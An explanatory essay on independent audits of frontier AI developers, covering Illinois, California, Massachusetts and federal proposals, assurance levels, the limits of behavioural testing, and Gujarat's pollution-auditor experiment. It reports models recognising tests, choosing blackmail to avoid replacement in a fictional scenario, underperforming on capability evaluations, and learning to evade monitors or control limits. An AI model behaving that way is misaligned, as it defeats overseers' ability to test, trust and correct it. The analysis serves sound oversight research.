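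Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check their compliance with the state's AI safety act and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can see whatever material the work reasonably requires and must report any significant deviation from the act. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

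These audits can catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but not one whose framework accepts a weak result.

The federal proposal goes further. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the proposal, a discussion draft that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released on 4 June 2026. According to the California committee's summary, a federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The organisation would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's framework, risk monitoring and mitigation were adequate. The centre would review the results and could refer cases to the Attorney General. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft would restrict state laws for three years, so it might replace the Illinois audits.

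A provision that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July would require outsiders to test AI models directly. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that independent evaluators would assess catastrophic risk every four months, and that the proposal has put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. Ryan (2026) writes in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that lawmakers want the strictest state safeguards in the country.

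The provision may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that it is part of an economic development bill whose House version has no rules on frontier models. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. The bill lapses unless they agree on a text and both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027.

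| Law or proposal | What the outsider checks | Plan or risk | How often | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A model's risks, by methods the assessor proposes | Risk | Only if a developer chooses | Signed, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Plan | Only if another law or a client calls for an audit | Signed, with registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
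| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Plan | Every year | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Compliance, and whether the framework and mitigation are adequate | Plan, and partly risk | Twice a year | Discussion draft |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | The catastrophic risk that a model poses | Risk | Every four months | Under negotiation |

Even after a model's risk has been assessed, someone has to set a limit on it. For example, an evaluator could report that a model's safeguards stop 97% of attempts to misuse it, but someone would still have to decide whether 97% is enough.

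### Four levels of assurance

How much an outside assessor can find out also depends on access. An assessor who can only send prompts to a model learns how it answers them. One who can also interview staff, read internal test results and examine training records may learn, for example, that the company ran the same test six times and reported the best result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous verification of a whole company.

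| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can establish | Whether it is possible now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of one system | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information and take fewer of the company's statements on trust | Risks across the company, including from models it uses only internally | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
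| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Auditors have enough access to verify continuously and detect deception | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet |

Auditors working at AAL-1 might well have accepted the San Bruno pipeline operator's record that the pipe was seamless. At AAL-2, they would have had more reason, and more access, to check where that record came from.

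Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated checks would cover whatever changes fastest. An annual audit such as Illinois's is too infrequent for safeguards whose block rates can change sharply within weeks.

The proposal has more than forty contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which assess AI models or test other products. They know what assessors need, but some of their employers could gain business if audits became common. The contributors do not claim that current methods are good enough, and they say nobody can yet rule out deception by the company being audited. An auditor who could rule it out would still have a problem if the model behaved differently during tests.

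### The argument that behaviour is not enough

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in four steps that some safety claims cannot be verified by any test that only observes what a model does.

1. AI laws and codes increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has only limited dangerous capabilities.
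2. Assessors mostly have behavioural evidence, meaning the model's answers and actions during tests and red-teaming.
3. A model that hides a dangerous property whenever someone tests it produces the same record as a model without that property.
4. A clean record therefore cannot show that the property is absent, however many tests the assessor runs.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also compare the kind of access that 21 laws, codes and other instruments seem to presuppose with what outside assessors can usually get. The mismatch was among the worst for California's SB 53, because confirming what developers say about catastrophic risk would require access to the model's internals, which assessors rarely have.

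The third step depends on whether models can tell that they are being tested, and there is good evidence that they often can. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of both tests and real use, drawn from 61 datasets. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

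Models may also act on this knowledge. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put models in a fictional company where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said it believed the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was probably being tested. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the belief changed the behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Making models more aware of being tested reduced their covert actions, and making them less aware increased them. All three experiments used models from 2025, and today's models are considerably more capable.

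### How far the argument goes

The conclusion is strictly true only if a model recognises every test. Suppose a model with a hidden objective misbehaves in 1% of the tests it mistakes for real use and never in those it recognises. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without misbehaving is (1 − 0.01(1 − *r*))^*n*, where *r* is the share of tests it recognises.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of 1,000 clean tests |
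|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| All | 100% |

If the model recognises none of the tests, 1,000 clean results are overwhelming evidence against the hidden objective. If it recognises 90% of them, the same results cut the odds that it has the objective by a factor of about 2.7, and if it recognises 99%, they are almost worthless as evidence. Disguising the tests better can therefore make clean results much more informative. But the assessor needs to know roughly how many tests the model recognises, and a model may recognise a test without saying so.

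A model could also behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, just as Volkswagen's software kept the pollution controls on in any situation that might have been a test. Such a model would be hard to catch. It would also behave well in most real use, which would limit the harm to the few occasions when it was confident that nobody was testing it, but those might be the occasions when it could do the most damage.

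The first step of the argument is its weakest. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk, but doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can satisfy the law with documents alone, and say they are measuring whether anyone could verify the underlying claim. They also checked only 4 of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. Their comparison is stronger evidence that compliance may reassure readers too much than that lawmakers have demanded the impossible.

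This problem affects tests of misuse safeguards less than tests for hidden objectives. A red-teamer who tries to get weapons advice past a filter does what a real attacker would do. A filter separate from the main model also has one narrow task and little opportunity to scheme. The model's own refusals are less reliable evidence, because a model that suspects a test may refuse more often than it would in real use.

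For misuse, the greater danger comes earlier, when the developer tests what a model can do. A model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly may stay below the capability threshold that would trigger strong safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present. A low score is much weaker evidence that the capability is missing.

### Looking inside the model

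One reply is to examine the model's internal activity as well as its outputs. A linear probe, for example, is a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in that activity. In research that Seth and Sankarapu cite, such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another experiment, teams searched for an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. The teams with tools for looking inside the model did clearly better than one that had no access to the model's data.

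The researchers in these studies had access to the models' internals, which outside assessors rarely get. They also knew which answers were deceptive or which objective to look for, because they had set up the experiments. A probe that detects deception staged for an experiment may miss kinds that researchers haven't anticipated.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer would back a specific claim with three kinds of internal evidence.

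- A probe that predicts whether a prompt will trigger the behaviour in question, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon.
- An experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones the behaviour depends on.
- A comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training and was not there before.

An assessor would reproduce each result in a secure computing environment that keeps the model secret, and would publish the outcome whether or not it supported the developer. An independent body would set the pass marks beforehand. For example, the probe would need to score at least 0.95, where random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

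The fixed pass marks and the duty to publish failures would have helped with the English cladding tests, where manufacturers could advertise one pass and keep quiet about failures. But the pilot would not settle the hardest cases. Its example claim is that a model refuses certain requests, which ordinary tests already measure fairly well, and confirming how a refusal works does not rule out a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu also expect only the simpler parts to be practical today, on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and the largest models are several times that size.

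They concede that internal evidence could become as fragile as behavioural evidence, since a developer might train a model to produce a convincing probe result. They hope three different kinds of evidence will be harder to fake than one. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask for narrower claims rather than accept weaker proof.

### Watching real use and claiming less

Another reply is to monitor models after release. A model can't correctly conclude that real use is a test, so its behaviour there is what matters. Monitoring also covers requests that no tester thought of. It would detect common problems quickly, but it would detect a rare problem too late if the first sign is a catastrophe. It also depends on the monitor recognising bad behaviour, and a capable model might learn what the monitor looks for.

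A related approach, AI control, assumes that the model may be hostile and limits what it can do, for example by having a person or another model approve risky actions. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as a complement to internal inspection. If the limits hold, nobody has to know whether the model is hostile. Assessors can test the limits, which is easier than proving that the model has no hostile motive, though a clever model may find a way round them that the testers missed.

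The easiest response to the limits of testing is to claim only what the evidence supports. An outsider can verify the claim that five skilled teams each spent 400 hours on a system and none found a universal jailbreak, but not the claim that the system is safe against misuse. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to distinguish between claims that behavioural tests can support and claims about hidden properties, so that passing a behavioural test does not count as proof of both.

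Some defenders of behavioural testing point out that aviation regulators also rely on tests and structured safety arguments, which don't provide certainty. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. The distinction is fair, but it matters most for hidden objectives. A regulator can require a developer to close a known jailbreak within three days without knowing what objectives the model has.

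Good tests are hard to design, even for narrow claims. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what the assessor intends. An assessor therefore has to make many judgement calls, and the client may have a financial interest in all of them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

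The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules, which assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at some of these factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

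Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, such as soot and dust. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had missed or concealed at least seven out of eight violations. Many of their false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

Average emissions from factories under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, even though the legal limits had not changed. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

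### Who pays for AI assessments

In Illinois and under the federal draft, the developer would hire the assessor, as the Gujarat factories hired their auditors. Both of California's laws allow the company being assessed to pay the assessor. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but an assessor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client, as Gujarat's auditors did.

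AB 1405 has more detailed rules. Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They may not work on a company's audit if, within the past 12 months, they had a significant role there in the subject being audited. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the final version does not. These rules address obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still have the ordinary commercial incentive to please their clients.

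Assessors also depend on developers for access. METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, an attack in which an OpenAI model took part. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free. This does not suggest that METR went easy on OpenAI. But an investigation that needs free credits from a company can take place only if the company agrees to it, and the company could stop giving credits to an assessor whose findings it disliked.

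All three of the Gujarat reforms have a possible equivalent for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund that a public body would use to pay assessors. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the California committee quotes, suggests government or pooled funding for assessors. The public body could also choose the assessor. Brundage and colleagues would at least use standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable assessor.

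Repeat measurements are the hardest to copy. In Gujarat, a second technician could put an instrument into the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two red teams may honestly reach different results on the same safeguard because one had a better idea. A regulator could instead test the assessors with a model that has a known weakness, as Kaur suggests for calibrating red-teamers. It could then remove assessors who repeatedly missed the weakness, whether they were careless or too lenient.

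The comparison with Gujarat has limits. A handful of frontier developers can't provide the statistical evidence that 473 factories did, and assigning assessors at random achieves little if only two or three are qualified. AI assessors' reputations are also more public than those of a dye factory's auditors, so they have more to protect. But auditors in Gujarat misreported emissions even though the regulator had a legal limit and an instrument for measuring them. An AI assessor with no agreed threshold could favour a client without reporting a false number.

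### The shortage of assessors

Industry groups object that hardly anyone is qualified to do this work. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". NetChoice (2026), another trade association, told Illinois legislators that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier models, yet that companies could face penalties of up to $3 million for not complying.

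These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but their opponents largely agree with them about the shortage. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported California's two laws, complained that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues list growing the field without losing quality among their most urgent challenges. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

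The objection is stronger against some duties than others. An Illinois auditor has to check whether a developer published its framework, ran the tests it promised and reported incidents on time. An experienced compliance auditor with technical help could do this. Judging whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker takes rarer skills. But few companies are large enough to fall under these laws. If there were six, Massachusetts would need 18 assessments a year, so a few very good teams could be enough.

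Many of the people with those skills work for the developers or used to. Strict rules on past employment would make assessors more independent but would also shrink the pool. The field is unlikely to grow enough by itself, because few people will train for a job that nobody is required to pay for. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and a separate body to audit the auditors, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

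Under the current schedule, the first compulsory audits in Illinois will begin on 1 January 2028. California must have its criteria for designating assessors by the same day, and will start requiring auditors to register a year later.
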